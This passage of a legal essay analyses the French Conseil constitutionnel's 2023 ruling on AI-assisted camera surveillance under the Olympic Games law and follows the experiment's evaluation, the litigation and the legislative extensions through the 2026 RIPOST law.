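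The decision is less convincing about the model. If engineers cannot tell how a deep learning system reaches its results, as La Quadrature du Net had argued, requiring developers to make its criteria verifiable does not ensure that they can. The Conseil counted this duty as a safeguard without asking whether developers could fulfil it. In the part of the decision on genetic tests, it had declined to question Parliament's choices in the light of current science unless they were manifestly inappropriate. It did not repeat that formula for article 10 but showed similar restraint.

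In June 2018 the Conseil had upheld fully automated administrative decisions, partly because the authority must be able to explain in detail to the person concerned how the algorithm worked in their case. The authority could not base such a decision solely on software that revises its own rules without human validation. The ban on decisions based on an alert alone also has the awkward side effect that this duty to explain does not arise under Article 10, because Article 10 produces no automated decision.

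De la Bruyère also read the rules on administrative documents as letting people obtain an algorithm's source code only when it forms the basis of an individual decision. Even if that condition were met, the supplier could probably invoke trade secrets. The safeguard that protects a festival-goer from an automatic sanction therefore also makes it harder for outsiders to check the software for discrimination. In April 2020, the Conseil had dealt with such a problem by requiring universities to publish their criteria for assessing applicants and to state how far they had used algorithms. It required nothing comparable of the suppliers or operators of the camera software.

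de la Bruyère gave Parliament and the Conseil credit for looking for a balance between privacy and safety, but did not think they had quite achieved it. He called the Conseil's review relatively light, and warned that it left room to move towards more intrusive techniques in small steps. In a 2023 conference paper, Camille Righetti made a broader criticism, describing French constitutional law as a blind spot in the protection of privacy against digital surveillance. Paragraph 33 is the best evidence against that description, since there the Conseil recognised a new kind of intrusion. The paragraphs after it fit the description better, because they mostly list what article 10 provides.

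### The end date and a later challenge

The deputies had objected that the experiment would outlast the Games by more than six months. The Conseil replied in paragraph 47 that Parliament had fixed a precise end date and that the experiment was not intended only for the Games. It did not examine whether a shorter trial would have been enough.

Under paragraph 48, Parliament must act on the evaluation's findings when it decides whether to make the system permanent. In particular, it must consider how effective the software was in preventing breaches of public order, given the harm to privacy. The Conseil added that it could then re-examine the system's constitutionality in light of the evaluation. It had used a similar clause in December 2019 for an experiment that let the tax and customs authorities collect data from online platforms.

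A permanent version of article 10 would be a new law, so it could be referred to the Conseil before promulgation even if paragraph 48 did not exist. After promulgation, a party to a court case can ask for the Conseil to review a provision that affects their rights, through a procedure called a priority question of constitutionality. But the courts normally refuse to send the Conseil a provision it has already upheld, unless circumstances have changed.

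Paragraph 48 helps challengers in both situations. They can present the evaluation as a change of circumstances, and the Government cannot simply reply that the Conseil settled the matter in 2023. They can also use poor results as a constitutional argument as well as a political one, because a system that rarely detects anything useful is harder to justify when it analyses everyone who walks past.

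However, the clause triggers no automatic review, so someone still has to bring a case. The Conseil also did not rule that an ineffective system would be unconstitutional, or set a level of performance that the software had to reach. The clause refers to making the system permanent, so if Parliament extends the trial instead, the Government can argue that a full assessment is not yet due. In May 2026 the Senate was still debating such an extension, which would also widen the "experiment", under article 19 of the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026).

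### La Quadrature du Net's five grounds

The Conseil answered the deputies' complaints and did not mention the external contributions. Its reasoning can still be compared with La Quadrature du Net's five grounds, some of which overlapped with the deputies' complaints.

On the first ground, necessity, the Conseil recognised the aim of preventing disorder, left the prefect to judge whether each use was proportionate, and postponed the question of effectiveness to the evaluation. Its commentary reproduces the Government's explanation that nobody could watch all the images live. In 2020 the Paris police could use 3,762 cameras of their own and 37,800 belonging to others. These figures show that the police had more images than they could watch, but not that software would find the ones showing danger.

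In January 2022 the Conseil had ruled that a prefect may authorise drones only after checking that the police cannot use less intrusive means, or that those means would put officers in serious danger. It required "particular safeguards" for both drones and the camera software, but it did not attach this condition to the software. La Quadrature du Net had argued that nobody had shown why existing security measures were not enough. A similar condition would have made prefects answer that argument for every event.

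The Conseil did not expressly answer the second ground, which concerned the essential content of rights. La Quadrature du Net had asked for a test that comes before any balancing. The Conseil went straight to balancing privacy against public order, in effect rejecting the request without giving reasons. It mentioned freedom of movement and the collective expression of ideas only in its closing paragraph, where it found that article 10 violated neither, without discussing any deterrent effect on them.

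The third ground, disproportion, succeeded in part. Like the German court that La Quadrature du Net had cited, the Conseil treated analysing images as a separate intrusion from collecting them, but it considered the safeguards sufficient and so rejected the conclusion that the law was disproportionate. It left the biometric question to the Government's choice of events and did not address the use of camera images as training data. La Quadrature du Net had also warned that deleting those images does not erase what a model has learned from them. A company could keep the trained model, sell it abroad or adapt it to watch demonstrations. The experiment's end date does not answer this objection, because the model could still be used afterwards.

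The Conseil rejected the fourth ground, negative incompetence, reasoning that the law limited the purpose of the events and the decree had only to name them. It did not discuss the 2004 ruling on fraud files that La Quadrature du Net had relied on. Article 10 is more precise about the risks than the law in that case was about the offences it covered, but it is no clearer about which behaviour counts as a sign of them. The Conseil also did not separately answer the deputies' complaint that the decree would set the training of agents. It could have cited its May 2021 ruling, which had let a decree set training requirements for municipal police with access to camera images.

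The Conseil did not expressly address the fifth ground, the delegation of police powers to private companies, in relation to article 10. It discussed the constitutional rule on such delegation only for article 13, which allows security staff of SNCF and RATP to watch certain images. It upheld that article because the staff do so in the presence and under the authority of police officers or gendarmes.

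The Conseil constitutionnel's account of its 2019 ruling on the tax experiment gives some idea of how it might have replied to La Quadrature du Net. In that ruling, it counted as a safeguard the fact that the authorities could entrust a contractor only with designing the tools, not with collecting, processing or storing data. By that standard, a private company could design the camera software as long as public agents operated it. But the 2019 ruling does not resolve La Quadrature du Net's objection that the design already determines what the agents notice.

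In paragraph 49 the Conseil declared that article 10, subject to the reservation, violated no "other constitutional requirement". That wording covers arguments the Conseil never discussed, including the one about private companies. Anyone who wanted to raise them against the same text in a later court case would first have to show that circumstances had changed.

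## Criticism of the ruling and the fate of the experiment, May 2023 to December 2026

La Quadrature du Net and its allies had not expected to win. When the deputies referred the law to the Conseil in April 2023, the Observatoire des libertés et du numérique (2023), a coalition that includes the association, wrote that the Conseil's record of upholding recent security laws did not bode well. The coalition's members promised to act against each use of the software whatever the Conseil decided.

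### Objections to the ruling and to the software

Opponents' criticism of the ruling itself was brief and general. On 16 November 2023 the Conseil struck down a provision on remotely activating the microphones and cameras of people's electronic devices. A week later the Observatoire des libertés et du numérique (2023) welcomed that decision but did not see it as a change of course. The coalition listed the approval of algorithmic video surveillance among recent decisions in which the Conseil had shown little regard for freedoms, and accused it of going along with the drift towards ever more security measures. It objected to the outcomes of these decisions without addressing the Conseil's reasoning on article 10, including its agreement with opponents that analysing images intrudes on privacy separately from filming.

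Opponents could use an argument in the November statement against the May ruling. The Conseil had objected to remote activation because it would capture third parties who happened to be within range, and the coalition noted that this limit could be used against other kinds of surveillance. Under article 10, nearly everyone whose image the software analyses is a bystander. The likely reply is that a remotely activated phone can record people in their homes without their knowledge, whereas article 10 covers cameras in public places and normally requires notice.

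La Quadrature du Net's activity report, *Bilan d'activités 2023*, gives the ruling one entry in a list of closed cases, recording that the Conseil upheld the law with reservations. Only one of those reservations concerned article 10. The report discusses the technology at greater length, calling it mass biometric surveillance and describing France as the first European country to legalise it. The Conseil had answered that charge by citing the ban on biometric data, without settling what counts as biometric.

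By May 2024 La Quadrature du Net was focusing on the word "experiment". It called the trial "a hypocritical maneuver" to legalise, in small steps, equipment that the police already used widely. It pointed out that the Senate had passed a bill in June 2023 for a three-year trial of facial recognition, and that the Government had since fast-tracked a bill on transport security without waiting for the evaluation of the Olympic experiment. The Senate bill is an ambiguous example, because the Government told the Senate that it was too soon for facial recognition. La Quadrature du Net saw this as tactical, but it could also have been a real refusal.

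The Conseil examined whether the trial had a defined purpose and an end date, not why Parliament wanted it. This provides a formal answer to the charge of bad faith, but that answer holds only if Parliament keeps to the end date, which it can change.

Article 10 has no numerical threshold, although some press reports also gave it one of 300 people. The Conseil constitutionnel mentioned 300 spectators only when discussing body scanners at venues.

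### The decree of 28 August 2023

The Government published its list of predetermined events three months after the law. CNIL's *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?* gives eight, which closely follow the list the Government had sent the Conseil. Crowd movements and excessive density now count as separate events. More usefully, the decree covers only people who have fallen, whereas the Government had announced "people on the ground", which would have included anyone sleeping or sitting on the pavement. The decree also leaves out loitering, so the RATP could not have used article 10 to repeat its Les Halles test. Much of what the 38 organisations had feared for beggars and homeless people is therefore absent from the list, although software may still flag a person asleep in a doorway as having fallen. A later government could also remove this protection by amending the decree,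 without going back to Parliament.

The Conseil had also told the Government to make sure that each event could reveal a serious risk at the gatherings where it occurred. A single national list of events can only partly do this. What counts as "too high a density" differs between a station platform and the area in front of a stage, and the wording gives no figure, so someone has to set the threshold when configuring the software. La Quadrature du Net had raised this problem in its argument about private suppliers, which neither the Government nor the Conseil had answered.

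### Concerts, matches and stations

In late April 2024 the Paris police prefecture authorised SNCF and RATP to use software from the start-up Wintics on hundreds of cameras in some of the city's railway and metro stations. According to La Quadrature du Net, the prefecture cited the crowds that football matches and concerts would bring. It selected four of the eight events for the software to detect: entry into a prohibited area, excessive density, crowd movements and abandoned objects.

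La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) recounts that later authorisations covered Taylor Swift's concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain football matches. The association cites them as proof that the authorities interpret "particularly exposed" to terrorism or serious harm very broadly. All these events fall within the wording of article 10, and the Government had told the Conseil that concerts could qualify. But the authorisations do support the legal scholars who had doubted that this condition would exclude many large events.

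The timing of the authorisations could also make them hard to challenge in the administrative courts, though the Conseil had counted access to those courts among the safeguards. Taurinya, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n°CL468*, gave the example of an order that the prefecture published on 6 May 2024, allowing the software in two RATP stations from 7 to 14 May. An opponent had one day to find the order, instruct a lawyer and persuade a judge to act before the software started. A challenge does not automatically suspend an order, so a ruling through the ordinary procedure would come after the week was over.

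La Quadrature du Net tried to shorten the first of those steps by building Attrap'Surveillance, a tool that searches the official bulletins in which prefects publish their decisions and posts on the social network Mastodon when it finds authorisations for drones or camera software. The tool found the first orders under article 10 in mid-April 2024, but it cannot give opponents more time than the prefect allows.

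### What the evaluation found

A committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a senior member of the Conseil d'État, carried out the evaluation that the law required. The evaluation became public in January 2025. The committee found that the software's performance varied widely with the operator, the kind of event and the position of the cameras. The software was better at detecting people in prohibited areas than at estimating crowd density.

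The software did worst with abandoned objects, a case close to the minister's own example of the backpack. At SNCF it raised 270 such alerts, of which 62 per cent were false and only 21, about one in thirteen, were relevant. Agents can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, so a low rate of useful alerts is not enough reason to reject a system that looks for rare and serious dangers. But each false alarm takes an agent's attention away from the other screens, and the Government had justified the software by the shortage of that attention. The count leaves out the bags the software missed and does not show whether staff would have found the 21 without it.

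La Quadrature du Net took the report as direct criticism of the technology's effectiveness and usefulness. But according to the record published by the Assemblée nationale, a supporter of extending the trial told the law committee in late 2025 that the 2023 law had left too little time to prepare for the 2024 Games, particularly to get the camera software ready, and that further testing was needed to assess the technology's full potential.

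The supporter's argument has some merit. The first authorisations came almost a year after the law and only about three months before the Games, and one summer of exceptional policing is a poor guide to ordinary conditions. But supporters could call for more testing after almost any disappointing result, and article 10 set no level of performance below which the trial would count as a failure.

### Complaints and court cases

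La Quadrature du Net aimed most of its legal action at software that the police, towns and transport operators were using outside article 10. In May 2024 it complained to the CNIL about Prevent PCP, an EU-subsidised project in which SNCF, RATP and several companies tested software that detected abandoned luggage by identifying and tracking its owner. The software had run for months at the Gare du Nord and the Gare de Lyon in Paris, and more recently at Marseille-Saint-Charles. Two of the companies, Atos and ChapsVision, also supplied the Olympic experiment.

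The association argued that these deployments had no legal basis. The deployments also show that the method of detection determines whether the software analyses people. A program can detect a bag that stays in one place without analysing people, but a program that looks for the bag's owner has to follow a person from camera to camera. The decree names "abandoned object" as an event to detect and leaves the method to the developer, subject to the ban on biometric data.

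La Quadrature du Net's cases against towns had mixed results. In 2023 the administrative court in Marseille rejected its challenge to the city's software, and the association appealed. In Orléans, where the city had connected microphones to its surveillance cameras, the CNIL declared the combination illegal in September 2023. In December 2023 the Conseil d'État dismissed a case about BriefCam software in Moirans, a small town near Grenoble, on procedural grounds without deciding whether the software was legal. La Quadrature du Net won its parallel case in January 2025, when the administrative court in Grenoble found the town's use of BriefCam unlawful.

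The association had started that case in August 2021. A wait of more than three years may be tolerable when a town runs a system permanently, but an authorisation under article 10 lasts a month at most. La Quadrature du Net has also begun to doubt the independence of the Conseil d'État, and now tries to bring some disputes before the EU Court of Justice, starting with its challenge to the decree on police drones. That route could also suit the dispute over camera software, because the court can interpret the European definition of biometric data.

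### The first extension fails

The experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025. Shortly before that date, Parliament added an extension to the bill on transport security. On 24 April the Conseil struck down the extension as a legislative rider, finding that it lacked even an indirect link with the original bill.

The decision concerned parliamentary procedure. The Conseil did not say whether a longer trial would be constitutional or consider the evaluation that had appeared three months earlier. It nonetheless applied the procedural rule strictly, since SNCF and RATP were among the main users of the software. La Quadrature du Net (2025) soon cited the decision as a precedent in a contribution against another law.

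The legal basis for the experiment had already expired, so prefects could issue no new authorisations until Parliament passed another law. For the first time since 2023, the end date had taken effect as the Conseil had described.

### The 2030 Winter Olympics law

The Government next used the bill on the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps. Article 35 of the bill revived the experiment until 31 December 2027. Accounts that describe an extension to 2028, or one of two more years, refer to this same provision. Parliament adopted the law on 5 February 2026.

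The date was hard to explain because the Games take place in 2030. Ecologist deputies in the Assemblée nationale proposed an amendment to run the trial only from 1 September 2029 to 1 March 2030, so that it would at least coincide with the event. The supporter who had complained of too little preparation time before the 2024 Games acknowledged the mismatch before the law committee, but argued that starting late had caused problems in 2024 and that an experiment "should not go on forever". Parliament, in the supporter's view, should test the software early, evaluate it and then decide.

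Supporters could also cite the security record of 2024. An Assemblée nationale report on the bill recalled the sabotage of several high-speed railway lines on the night before the Paris opening ceremony, though it accepted that not all the lessons of Paris would apply to the Alps. The sabotage is good evidence of a serious threat to the Games but weaker evidence for using AI cameras, since article 10 covers stations, vehicles, venues and the roads that serve them, not open railway track.

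Opposition had hardened since 2023, when the Socialist deputies told the Conseil that Parliament could allow such an experiment and asked only for clearer limits. In December 2025, *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) proposed, on the Socialist group's behalf, to delete the article, but the law committee refused. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), which had co-signed the 2023 contribution, wrote to a group of senators to oppose the bill's entire security chapter. LDH's *Projet de loi « Jeux olympiques et paralympiques 2030 »* (2025) warned of serious violations of fundamental freedoms and objected, among other things, to letting private guards inspect vehicles.

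In the debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), an opponent of the extension revived the argument about private suppliers, objecting that companies designed the algorithms and ran the systems, so public authorities had no real control over them. The speaker also said that towns were already using such software illegally. The claim about control goes too far, because article 10 requires certification, a test phase and operation by public agents or those of the transport companies. The claim about towns matches what La Quadrature du Net had found in its own cases.

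### The RIPOST law

Parliament acted before the new trial had produced results. In spring 2026 the Government put forward a wide-ranging bill on public order, known as RIPOST (no. 2850 in the Assembly), with tougher penalties for unauthorised raves and dangerous driving. According to the Sénat's agenda for the 20 May debate, article 19 would prolong the camera experiment and widen its scope. The joint committee's version, printed in the Assemblée nationale's *Réponses immédiates aux phénomènes troublant l’ordre public, la sécurité et la tranquillité* (2026), came before the deputies on 21 July, and Parliament adopted the law that month.

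The provision became article 50 of the final law, and La Quadrature du Net describes three changes. The experiment now runs until 2030. The software may be used around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm, permanently by their nature or because of exceptional circumstances. An authorisation can last three months, and the prefect can renew it for as long as the threat persists. A ministerial order determines which buildings qualify, but the list was still unknown in September 2026.

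The change from events to buildings matters more than the new date. In 2023 the Conseil approved article 10 partly because the law limited the software to gatherings with particular risks. The Conseil's one reservation requires the prefect to end an authorisation as soon as the conditions for it disappear. That duty has a practical effect when a festival is cancelled, but much less at a building that the law treats as permanently exposed, because the condition may never disappear. La Quadrature du Net concludes that the software could run almost continuously in such places. The text supports this, although the prefect must still renew the decision every three months.

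The Government had assured the Conseil that article 10 excluded political demonstrations because it covered only sporting, recreational and cultural events. Authorisations for buildings are not limited to such events, so if a march passes a station or public building on the list while an authorisation is in force, the cameras there will film the marchers and the software will analyse them. Opponents saw this risk, and an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale was meant to keep the software away from political and trade union gatherings. Taurinya and colleagues proposed a smaller safeguard, a delay of ten working days between publishing an authorisation and starting the software, but their amendment lapsed in June.

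Parliament's joint committee did, however, remove an amendment by the deputy Paul Midy to create a legal framework for software that analyses customers' movements in supermarkets. According to La Quadrature du Net, the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have both found such software illegal, yet shops continue to install it.

### The Conseil's second look

The Conseil reviewed the law before promulgation. On 14 August 2026 it upheld most of the law and struck down several provisions, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported from an AFP dispatch. It left Article 50 in place. By 1 September the law had appeared in the official journal, according to Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026).

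In its account of article 50, La Quadrature du Net mentions no new reservation and no finding on whether the software works. In 2023 the Conseil had put off that question until Parliament made the system permanent. Parliament has since extended the trial twice, still calling it an experiment, which postpones that decision to 2030, even though the committee's evaluation has been available since January 2025.

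Article 50 survived but may still be open to later challenge. Courts treat a provision as already upheld only if the Conseil examined it in its reasons and declared it constitutional in the formal ruling. If the Conseil only left the provision standing, a party to a court case can ask for a first review without proving that circumstances have changed. Someone contesting a three-month authorisation around a listed building would also have more time to bring the case than the spectators of May 2024 had.

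La Quadrature du Net still opposes the technology as a whole. It calls the extensions a "strategy of small steps" that prevents any real public debate, and no longer considers the experimental label credible. It also wants to know which companies will supply the software and whether the evaluation committee will continue its work. In January 2023 it correctly predicted that the trial would continue after the Games. The trial's expansion to buildings is also a partial move towards the general surveillance the group had described to the Conseil.

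By then, the association had partly turned its attention to other tools. In October 2026, during protests by school students and protests against the cost of living, La Quadrature du Net's *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026) described how the police could draw on street cameras, drones and videos that protesters had posted themselves. Officers can compare faces with a police file that includes people who were never prosecuted. The association cites an estimate by the investigative outlet Disclose of up to a million such searches in 2024. Article 10 authorises none of this, and its ban on facial recognition does not cover police searches carried out under other rules.
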